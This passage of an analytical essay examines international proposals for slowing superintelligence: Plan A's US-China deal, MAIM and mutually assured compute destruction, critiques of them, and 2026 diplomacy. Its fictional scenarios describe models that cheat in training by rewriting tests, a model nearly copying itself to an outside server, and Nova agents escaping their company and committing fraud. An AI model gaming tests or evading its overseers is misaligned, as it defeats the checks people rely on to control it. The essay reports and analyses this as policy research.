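Each government would have to expect more from the deal than from racing. Suppose sole control of superintelligence is worth 1 to a country, while defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. The country has a chance *p* of winning the race and a chance *c* of controlling the AI it builds. A shared future is worth *s*. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, so the country should prefer the deal when

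0.85*s* > *pc*.

Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China 20 per cent. If both governments think the winner has a 50 per cent chance of controlling its AI, the United States should accept any shared future worth more than 0.47, and China any worth more than 0.12. If they put that chance at 90 per cent, China's threshold rises only to 0.21, but America's rises to 0.85. An American president who trusts the companies to control their AI therefore has little reason to share. These thresholds would be higher if the deal might collapse.

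The figures other than the 15 per cent are invented, but they show why the danger to the leader matters to the argument. Kokotajlo thinks that AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers under present conditions, and that superintelligence could let a president end American democracy. Nuclear weapons posed neither problem for the countries that built them, so the leader in AI has another reason for restraint. Sharing the future could also be worth much more than half as much as controlling it alone, because AI would make everyone so rich.

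*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see itself as the loser. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months but points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. China's leaders might not expect an eight-month lead to be decisive, and would then have little reason to accept what the critique calls "one of the most invasive deals in world history".

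Kokotajlo agreed that this would weaken the argument for Chinese consent, but replied that a stronger China would give the United States more reason to want a deal. In the model, two countries with equal chances of winning would each accept a shared future worth more than 0.29 if they also thought the winner had an even chance of controlling its AI. A deal is hardest to reach when both governments expect to win. If each put its own chance at 80 per cent and trusted its ability to control AI, each would demand a shared future worth at least 0.85.

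Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese companies build heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The United States could therefore begin without China's consent, but the president would have to risk some of the American lead before knowing whether China would follow.

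### Who settles a dispute?

Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor compute, but not how they would decide what to allow. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job in 2031. The method could be very valuable, but safety tests are done before release and would reveal little about a model that later gained new abilities. Chinese regulators want to allow the method and American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In general, governments in the scenario ban whatever most countries consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

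*Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half a deal. Agreements usually settle some questions by rule so that governments don't have to settle them by force. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, can in principle reach a different result from the one the stronger country would impose. The critique asks whether the plan, without such a procedure, is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It suggests that the gap may be deliberate, because a tiebreaker that suited one superpower would be unacceptable to the other. There is also little reason to expect wise decisions from whoever has the most bargaining power, although the scenario's governments repeatedly make them.

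Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and offered to adopt a better system if anyone could design one. Publishing research and handling each dispute as it arose would still be better than the present situation. In the *80,000 Hours* interview, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly without trusting each other. But both countries were already at war with a common enemy. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous misaligned AI is might not see it as that kind of enemy.

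The critic answered that the lack of procedures could stop governments from signing. The deal lets each side cripple the other's data centres, and leaders would want to know how a dispute would be handled before it got that far.

One possible remedy is a mutual veto, which would ban every new training method until both governments approved it. The plan already comes close to this, since the two countries raise the limit on AI ability together. A veto needs no tiebreaker and errs on the side of caution. But a government could also use it to block a method that helped its rival, or to demand a concession on trade or Taiwan. The governments would still bargain, but they would know in advance that a method stays banned if they can't agree.

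### How many things have to go right?

For a negotiated slowdown to succeed, American politicians must take superintelligence seriously and defy powerful companies. China must also agree, the monitoring must work, the deal must last and researchers must solve alignment. On the authors' own figures, the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A and avoid catastrophe is only about 4 to 17 per cent. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably not solve these problems in time.

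*Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, places the story halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. That mixture makes the story hard to judge. *Is it Actually a Deal?* finds it unclear which of the governments' later decisions are predictions and which are hopes. One commenter on the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues thought they had overlooked an obvious political outcome, in which a government that feared AI companies would take them over. Nationalisation might make a deal with China easier to enforce, but it would leave the United States with one developer instead of many.

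The authors reply that every other plan also needs luck, and that most look worse once someone explains in detail how they would succeed. They ask critics to compare Plan A with rival plans, not with a vague hope that things will turn out well. Parts of Plan A could also be useful without the rest. For example, if companies refused to publish their research, independent auditors with access to the underlying records would still be better than secrecy, though the public would have to trust the auditors.

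Timing is harder to fix. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that political support will probably grow as AI changes more of daily life, but that hidden projects are much more worrying if a deal begins after AI has automated coding. In the scenario, the agreement comes about a year before coding is automated. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, a later milestone, is the end of 2028, so the fictional president's 2029 offer could well come too late.

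## Could the threat to destroy data centres hold a slowdown together?

No court could punish a superpower for breaking an AI treaty, so each side would need its own threat against the other. Two proposals base that threat on advanced AI's dependence on large, expensive data centres, which a rival could disable or blow up.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published the first in March 2025. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear power would attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*, the methods include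 espionage, cyberattacks, tampering by insiders, and strikes on data centres or their suppliers.

Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposes MAIM, predicts that states will sabotage one another's AI projects with or without a declared policy, because superintelligence would threaten their survival and data centres are easier to attack than to defend. It also recommends preparing for this openly. If governments announce in advance how they would escalate, nobody should expect a dash for superintelligence to succeed, so everyone has a reason to go slower.

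The second proposal, mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to sign a treaty and then put their new data centres where the other side can destroy them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM. The main difference is that both governments consent to MACD, whereas MAIM needs no treaty and threatens data centres wherever they are.

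### What would a strike under MAIM achieve?

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a LessWrong post, models how far strikes would set a country back. Chinese leaders, for example, would have to believe before ordering a strike that the United States was about to reach superintelligence and would use it to crush China, and that China could bear American retaliation. The post predicts that China would try spying and hacking first. But each cyberattack would reveal a flaw that the victim could repair, and after a few attacks American companies would cut their training systems off from outside networks and screen their staff.

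The model forecasts a country's compute, removes some of it, and measures how much later the country reaches a given level of AI. Destroying even 90 per cent of existing compute makes little difference, because the country adds more compute each year than the last and soon replaces the loss. Bombing the few advanced chip factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacker strikes early. By the time AI looks frightening enough to justify an attack, the target has already installed most of the chips it needs. The longest delays come from destroying new data centres as they open, but doing so would make it hard to negotiate a peace afterwards.

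According to the post, strikes would probably delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if they came in the year before it would otherwise arrive. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons.

The attacked country can also concentrate its remaining compute. In the model, the government may seize 90 per cent of the surviving compute and give it to the leading company, which uses all of it for research. This nearly offsets the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore bring American superintelligence closer. The post's term for this effect is "involuntary industrial policy".

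These results depend on the AI Futures Project's estimates of how fast software improves. If research needs more compute than those estimates imply, strikes would cause a longer delay. The model also covers only attacks on compute, but a state might attack power stations or researchers instead.

MAIM is least credible coming from China, which has the most reason to use it because it is behind in compute. China would have to destroy more targets than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to reach them. China also depends on Nvidia chips from the same factories it would need to bomb, so an attack might leave it further behind.

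*To MAIM or not to MAIM* considers the whole MAIM framework unrealistic and warns that the AI race increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. It recommends making AI systems harder to disable. That makes sense for each country, but if every country did it, the threat that MAIM relies on would weaken.

### Data centres as hostages

MACD is meant to solve these problems by agreement. In Plan A, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also have kill switches that stop them working unless the rival country keeps sending a code. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that kill switches and the option of sending troops make up for each other's weaknesses. Somebody might find a way round a kill switch, though it is bloodless, while sending troops is crude but harder to get round.

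Under MACD, a government can read the records of every training data centre as they appear online, rather than relying on spies as it does under MAIM. Kokotajlo expects rival companies and foreign governments to notice a dangerous project almost immediately. He thinks the new data centres should be destroyed if a country starts an intelligence explosion and ignores all protests, or if it stops publishing its records. An unrelated conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, could also end the arrangement.

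Chinese troops would then advance on the sites in Mongolia, and the American staff would destroy the chips before leaving. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains why the sites should be so close to the rival. If they were further away, the two armies might fight over them, the owner might keep them, or the rival might decide destroying them was too much trouble. Afterwards each country would fall back on "cold storage", an agreed reserve of chips that reflects the balance of power before the deal.

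Canada and Mongolia might object to hosting a foreign power's most obvious military target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that the hosts might receive money, access to the records or part ownership. The hosts would also gain the ability to destroy the data centres themselves.

The strongest critique, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, doubts that either side could act fast enough if the other cheated. A country that cheated could tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AIs to find its flaws. It could also disable the kill switches first, fly in troops to defend the buildings, and copy the new model's weights elsewhere before the chips were lost. Forethought suggests barring AIs everywhere from looking for such flaws, and barring each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. Even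 with these bans, a delay of a few days might be enough for the cheating country to win.

### Would anyone give the order?

Forethought points out that under MACD the fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would protect a country that cheated. If the United States broke the deal, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's.

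A rival would have to destroy a country's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because otherwise the country could quickly rebuild. Plan A places these factories and robots in zones where the rival can destroy them. By the late 2030s they make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against a decision like this.

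China would also lose ground by punishing the United States. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. The reserves in cold storage are still split according to the old balance, with 80 per cent for the United States and 8 per cent for China. Destroying everything else would leave the United States with ten times China's compute, up from less than twice. The United States might even be tempted to end the deal itself, because it would regain its old lead in chips, although China would keep the published algorithms.

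Kokotajlo agrees that the economic damage would be enormous but considers that an advantage. He thinks governments should not be able to destroy each other's compute over a tariff dispute, but that they would still do it to stop a rival from conquering them. He also describes how the threat could fail. Several years into the deal, a new American president wants faster AI development, and companies say that progress in alignment has made superintelligence safe. Other governments are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck the world economy. The United States goes ahead, the others do not carry out their threat, and everyone hopes it turns out well.

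Kokotajlo argues that even this would be better than the present situation, because experts would have had years to examine the safety claims, and because other governments would hold back only if they thought the danger was modest. The second reason is weak, since governments might also hold back to avoid a certain and immediate economic cost when the danger was uncertain and further off.

In a comment under *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic raises a related problem with the trigger. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the warning of an intelligence explosion would come from experts who often disagree. Leaders might therefore worry less about the threat's official purpose than about its other uses. A country whose economy relied less on chips could destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage, or an unstable president could do it on impulse.

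As the stock of chips grows, Forethought suggests programming very reliable AIs to bomb data centres without a human decision when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable. But a false alarm could then ruin two economies before either government could contact the other, as in the "Hot War" ending, where automated systems retaliate within seconds. The plan also requires AI that governments can trust with such a decision, and they would be signing the deal because they did not yet have such AI.

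### A third power, or no clear line

With more AI powers, a leader has more potential saboteurs to fear under MAIM. But each may wait for another to act, since only the attacker would face retaliation while all the others would benefit. An attack on the leader also helps the country in second place, so it is less attractive to a country in third.

A third power creates a different problem for MACD. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. Forethought points out that neither superpower could then destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and could not stop China and Europe if they secretly worked together.

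A kill switch could make a chip depend on codes from several countries. If any one of them could shut the chips down, each extra country would add a chance of error or abuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of cutting off its codes without good reason. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent with two countries and 40 per cent with five. Governments could instead require several countries to agree before a shutdown, but then a country that cheated could avoid one if enough friendly countries refused. Kokotajlo expects a lot of squabbling over who gets this power, and thinks this could prevent a deal.

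Both threats also work best against a sudden, obvious violation. If AI improves gradually, destroying data centres may never look better than waiting another month. Kokotajlo accepts that under MACD countries will go ahead with projects that frighten others only moderately, and that the penalty will be something like a tariff or exclusion from the Olympics. As the economy comes to depend more on AI, carrying out the threat would do more harm, so a country can probably get away with larger violations.

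Slow progress also makes the threat less necessary. Kokotajlo argues that if an intelligence explosion needs a lot of compute and time, governments will find it easier to regulate, because they can watch the large data centres and have months to object. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence quickly, the companies' huge data centres could do so even faster, so having no agreement would also be more dangerous.

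### The dry tinder objection

Forethought's main worry is that Plan A holds back improvements in software but lets companies keep building chips and robots, which Forethought compares to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed, companies could use all the compute they had accumulated for an intelligence explosion.

In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

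Software adds to the potential for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because a cheat could immediately use all the published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous. The number of companies and countries with enough compute to trigger such a jump also grows during the 2030s.

This makes a deal less stable and its collapse more dangerous. A secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government that suspected a rival of planning one might start its own first, even if the suspicion was wrong. Before anyone had confirmed a violation, power could shift so far that a government would lose more from the shift than from a war.

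How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Let *N* be the risk of catastrophe with no deal, *L* the risk if a deal lasts, *C* the risk if it collapses, and *p* the chance that it lasts. The deal reduces the overall risk when *pL* + (1 − *p*)*C* < *N*, which means that

*p* > (*C* − *N*) / (*C* − *L*).

The risks in this table are invented, and the last column follows from them.

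| View of AI | Risk with no deal | Risk if the deal lasts | Risk if it collapses | The deal must last with a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 10% | 2% | 50% | 83% |
| Pessimistic | 90% | 2% | 95% | 5% |

An optimist might think that, without a deal, a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. They would see a failed deal as a disaster because it would supply the missing compute. A pessimist expects a catastrophe anyway, so they have little to lose by trying a deal.

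### How might a deal decline?

The AI Futures Project does not expect the deal to be very durable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down, or getting significantly worse, within ten years. That includes deals that decay but survive, so the chance of a complete collapse should be lower. If half of all deals did collapse completely, signing one would raise the optimist's risk from 10 to 26 per cent and lower the pessimist's from 90 to about 49 per cent.

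The post's author gives a 95 per cent chance of a great future after ten years of Plan A done well, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. On those figures, Plan A would be worth trying if it had more than about a 21 per cent chance of lasting, even if a collapsed deal always ended badly. A cruder slowdown that only caps compute would need at least a 40 per cent chance of lasting, because the author gives it only a 50 per cent chance of leading to a great future. The AI Futures Project can therefore recommend its deal while accepting that it might well fail, but someone with the same doubts about treaties who is optimistic about AI without a slowdown should refuse it.

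If the chance of the deal breaking down were the same every year, 50 per cent over ten years would mean about 29 per cent in the first five years and another 21 per cent in the next five. An early breakdown would be little comfort, because compute grows a hundredfold in the first three years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats breakdown as a bigger danger than secret projects, which it gives about a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the deal or being on course to do so.

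Voters may lose interest in a deal if no disaster happens, and a new president or success in alignment could weaken support for it, as in Kokotajlo's story of the bluff. A deal might also decay without anyone leaving it, if governments published their records a little later each year or made inspections a little harder. No single step of this kind would justify destroying a data centre, so MACD offers little protection against gradual decay.

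China's progress under the deal would also strain it. Plan A gives China far more compute than it would otherwise have, along with all the latest published algorithms. Forethought fears that if the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China's industrial strength might let it win the race, which could end in a global dictatorship. An American government that saw this coming would have a reason to leave the deal early, because it would be losing power relative to China. Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

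### More chips or better software?

Forethought's alternative is to ban new chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, companies would first have to build the extra compute, which takes time. Forethought leans towards starting with software because governments could allow more chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route. Allowing more chips first would be harder to reverse, since people would be reluctant to demolish valuable data centres and factories.

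The AI Futures Project replies that software progress is harder to reverse than growth in compute, because people can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm or easily keep it from secret projects. Plentiful compute also lets companies choose safer methods that are less efficient. An AI that reasons in readable words instead of neuralese may need ten times as much compute, but companies could supply that if compute is growing tenfold every year or two. Kokotajlo also suspects new kinds of AI are more likely to become misaligned than larger versions of familiar ones.

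Forethought concedes much of this and suggests favouring algorithms that work only on very large numbers of chips, so that a secret project could not use them. Kokotajlo calls Forethought's plan "very reasonable" and would be happy to see governments adopt it. The plan would also reduce the need for MACD, because there would be few new data centres to destroy and their owners would have less to gain by breaking the deal.

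## What brings rivals to an agreement?

In "Diplomacy", one of the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, a small accident leads the United States and China to negotiate. Human officials write every agreement, whereas AIs do the bargaining in Steven Veld's scenario. "Diplomacy" assumes that AI gets harder to align as it improves, that a crisis makes safety urgent, and that a worried public demands action.

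### From an accident to a ban on releases

Until late 2026 AI improves quickly and safety research lags behind. As in Plateau, models learn to cheat in training, for instance by rewriting the test that checks their work. Both governments see that AI could be a powerful weapon, but neither sets up a unified military programme. Their defence departments don't know what the companies have built, and a crisis in the Middle East takes up their leaders' time. An American audit finds that an AI for military logistics and targeting keeps recommending plans that favour the company that made it.

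This slow start on military AI probably makes the later deal easier. In "Arms Race", both countries have secret state projects by the end of 2026, so each already has a lot to hide when China proposes a pause.

Warnings alone achieve little. In 2026 the most cautious American company reports that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. The finding alarms researchers in America, Europe and China, who begin working together, but politicians pay little attention. Britain and Canada hold an AI security summit that September. They don't formally invite China, but many Chinese researchers come and help set up a working group on verifying future treaties. When the other G7 countries later ask the American president to share more information, he makes no commitment.

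In late 2027, copies of Nova, an AI agent sold by the leading American company, escape the company's control. They make about $140,000, mostly through online fraud and theft, before the company and the authorities shut them down.

The damage is trivial, but people wonder what a stronger AI might do. Within weeks AI safety tops the diplomatic agenda, and the president asks American companies to pause new releases. In early 2028 governments at a summit in Washington agree to pool money for alignment research and to found a Global AI Security Institute in London. The European Commission offers safety researchers 35 per cent of the compute in its new AI data centres. Governments also discuss a monitoring agency under the UN, but can't decide whether to create a new body or add a branch to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Work on more capable AI then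 resumes in both the United States and China.

The two countries make their own deal a year later, after a company asks for one. In February 2029 EthosAI, an American developer, announces that it cannot make its newest model safe enough to release. Its filters catch 95 per cent of attempts to get round the model's safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a biological weapon. EthosAI urges both governments to ban models above a certain level of ability, including those used only inside companies, because humans could lose control of a model during training. The president's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the greater threat, and they have no reliable way to check for secret Chinese projects.

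The American and Chinese leaders negotiate over a hotline set up after Nova's escape, and settle for less than EthosAI wanted. Each agrees to stop its companies from releasing more capable models and to protect its data centres better, but the companies can keep developing AI internally. The leaders also ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations.

This deal is as easy to check as the matching laws in "Decentralised mayhem". It should keep the best models away from terrorists, but it does little to make a preventive war less likely. In the bargaining model, the balance of power depends on what armies and laboratories can do, and the deal lets both keep advancing. It may even hide shifts in power, since neither government can any longer judge the other's progress from the products on sale.

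### Two endings from the same deal

In "Licensed utopia", researchers soon make models much harder to misuse, and both governments let companies run newer models in a few very secure data centres. In October 2029 FrontierAI, the company that built Nova, finds a way to tell with high accuracy whether a model is being deceptive. Six months later, companies, European academics and safety institutes have a method that stops models from scheming against their makers by using older, trusted models to examine newer ones.

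By late 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries have signed a treaty. It lets private companies develop AI up to a set level of ability, which members review every year and can raise by a supermajority. To get a licence, a company must use standard alignment methods and accept audits and on-site inspections by the IAEA. It also pays a 25 per cent tax on AI, and members share the revenue according to population and development needs. Global growth eventually reaches 7 per cent a year.

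The treaty still comes under strain. A country outside it tries to steal a licensed company's model weights. The cyberattack fails, but investigators learn that two researchers gave away important algorithms under blackmail. The members temporarily suspend new licences. The EU then proposes keeping all the best models in public data centres, and licensed companies and other governments object that this would stifle innovation.

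In "Unstable pause", companies switch to models that no longer reason in readable text, so researchers lose their best way of inspecting them. The ban on releases also prevents universities everywhere and safety institutes outside America from studying the newest models, and the older ones they can study may be too simple to hide deception. Some experts want to give the weights to a few trusted scientists, but both governments hesitate because the models have military uses.

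Diplomats discuss a complete halt to AI development but cannot find a way to verify it. Nobody knows whether a government could remove or bypass tamper-resistant monitoring devices on its chips, or make unprotected chips in secret. Each country could post auditors in the other's chip factories, but bribery and evasion would still be possible. Meanwhile, some American officials come to believe that within two years military AI could be decisive in a conflict over Taiwan.

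In July 2031, FrontierAI's chief executive asks a new president to relax the pause. The company's latest system does research about as well as a specialist scientist in most fields, and FrontierAI could run tens of thousands of copies at fifty times human speed. The president allows a twelve-month trial on isolated government computers, and China does the same within days. Both governments say publicly that the trials will build confidence, but their generals treat them as a race.

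The two endings start from the same agreement, so they differ mostly because of progress in alignment, not because of the agreement's terms. Once researchers have a method that works, a treaty can require companies to use it and inspectors can check that they do. Without such a method, governments can only stop AI development or let it continue. The scenario assumes a breakthrough in only one ending, so the comparison doesn't show that diplomacy leads to better alignment.

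Access for outside researchers depends less on luck. European academics help find the solution in "Licensed utopia", but the ban on releases in "Unstable pause" shuts them out. Governments could avoid that mistake by writing access for selected scientists into the first agreement.

Verification is the least convincing part of the happier ending. Companies that want a licence have a good reason to let inspectors in, but a government running a secret military project does not. Özcan and colleagues don't explain how the IAEA would find such a project, although the talks in "Unstable pause" fail because of this problem. Better alignment would make a hidden project's AI less likely to escape human control, but the country that owned it could still use it to win a war.

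### Four conditions for a deal

Together, the scenarios suggest that rivals are most likely to reach a deal after a visible accident, and when they are roughly equal, can check on each other, and include few with large amounts of compute. A deal may be possible without all four conditions. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, the new president makes China an offer without waiting for a disaster.

In some scenarios, a visible accident brings rivals to an agreement. In "Diplomacy", politicians ignore a report that a model nearly escaped, then act when another model escapes and steals a modest sum. An accident also leads to the treaty in RAND's Corked Bottle, and a crime wave leads to the matching laws in "Decentralised mayhem". Slow progress gives governments time to respond. More than a year passes between Nova's escape and the deal on releases, while the whole takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts nine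 months. But if small accidents happened every few months for twenty years, people might get used to them. More AI powers make an accident somewhere more likely, though other governments may find it easier to blame foreign carelessness than to restrain their own companies.

**Rough equality.** The United States refuses a pause in "Arms Race" while it is ahead and feels safe. Slow progress makes a lead of a few months less valuable, so it brings rivals closer to equality in practice. The effect of extra powers is less obvious. Suppose *n* equally strong countries each have a 1/*n* chance of winning the race, and a shared future is worth 1/*n* to each of them. With the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe that Kokotajlo sees even under Plan A, a country should prefer the deal when

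0.85/*n* > *c*/*n*,

where *c* is its chance of controlling the AI it builds. The *n* cancels out, so each country should sign if it puts that chance below 85 per cent, however many rivals it has. If AI makes everyone so rich that a shared future is worth more than an equal slice, extra rivals make the deal more attractive. This assumes that the deal needs every country. If it does not, each may hope that the others will sign while it carries on.

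Being able to check compliance helps rivals reach an agreement. The two governments in "Diplomacy" agree to limit activities they can observe, such as releases of products and open models, but fail to limit hidden ones. Slow progress would give engineers time to develop monitoring devices for chips. It would also give companies and armies time to use AI in more of their work, so inspectors would have more to examine and would learn more secrets. Each additional power adds sites to inspect and another rival that wants to inspect everyone else's.

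**Agreement is easier when few parties have large amounts of compute.** In "Diplomacy", two leaders can limit releases by themselves because the leading companies are American or Chinese. That might not last if progress were slow, since cheaper chips would let more countries build what only two can afford now. "Licensed utopia" deals with this by admitting dozens of members and settling disputes by supermajority vote, the kind of rule one critic says *AI 2040* lacks. But it is hard to imagine the United States and China both accepting that smaller countries could outvote them on a matter of national survival.

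### A cartel for military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more modest plan in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published with Perry World House. They think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are so widespread that inspection would reveal too much. A nuclear inspector can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an AI inspector might have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an IAEA for AI models, which "Licensed utopia" relies on.

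One proposal is to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, as happened with missiles and space rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, to survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground. Observers could then tell which were weapons. Governments could similarly require military AI to carry a digital watermark, to run on special chips or isolated networks, and to give reasons for its decisions that people can audit.

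An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards, audit its members, and supply advanced military AI only to countries that complied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules for nuclear exports, works similarly and barred India from sensitive technology until 2008. Vaynman and Volpe think no single country could enforce such rules on AI, and they consider a deal between two superpowers too narrow because the EU and private companies also matter. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms, for example, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

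A watermark would identify a government's military AI if the government obeyed the rules, but a cheating government could leave the mark off and call the system civilian. The cartel would therefore still need intrusive audits. Vaynman and Volpe hope early rules would at least make cheating more expensive, as nuclear safeguards did when Iran tried to hide its programme.

They also admit that the cartel would work only if no country could keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it, and if the first to build artificial general intelligence could not eliminate its rivals. None of these conditions holds in *AI 2027*. They are much easier to meet if progress is slow and several powers stay close in capability, provided there are few enough of them to act as a cartel.

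### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026 by early December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued that Washington could learn from the talks how far China had got and where it was vulnerable. In terms of bargaining theory, such talks could reduce the problem of hidden information even if neither side promised anything.

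In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents, and he kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

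Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The real governments agreed on a channel more than a year before the hotline in "Diplomacy", which comes only after Nova's escape in late 2027.

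The American and Chinese statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore covers ordinary AI too, and its name doesn't mean the two governments have begun negotiating about AI far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

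Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November. The two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after the speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

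The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but the article does not mention a military agreement. The promise might matter in a crisis like "Hot War". But a human who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds would count as involved, and the other side would struggle to verify even that approval.

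Deeper agreements look unlikely while the American government expects to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and said China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

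Chinese officials have been more willing to talk about international rules. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should play a central role in governing AI and that China would continue its dialogue with the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements suggest that some people in the Chinese leadership's circle take the danger seriously, but they don't show that China would open its data centres to American inspectors.

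### Promises by companies

Several other plans in 2026 came from companies, their employees or a single government. On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Such audits could help a future treaty by giving inspectors records to examine. But the accord does not apply to Chinese companies, and it gives China no right to see the audit results.

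In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They recognised that companies can't coordinate a worldwide slowdown by themselves.

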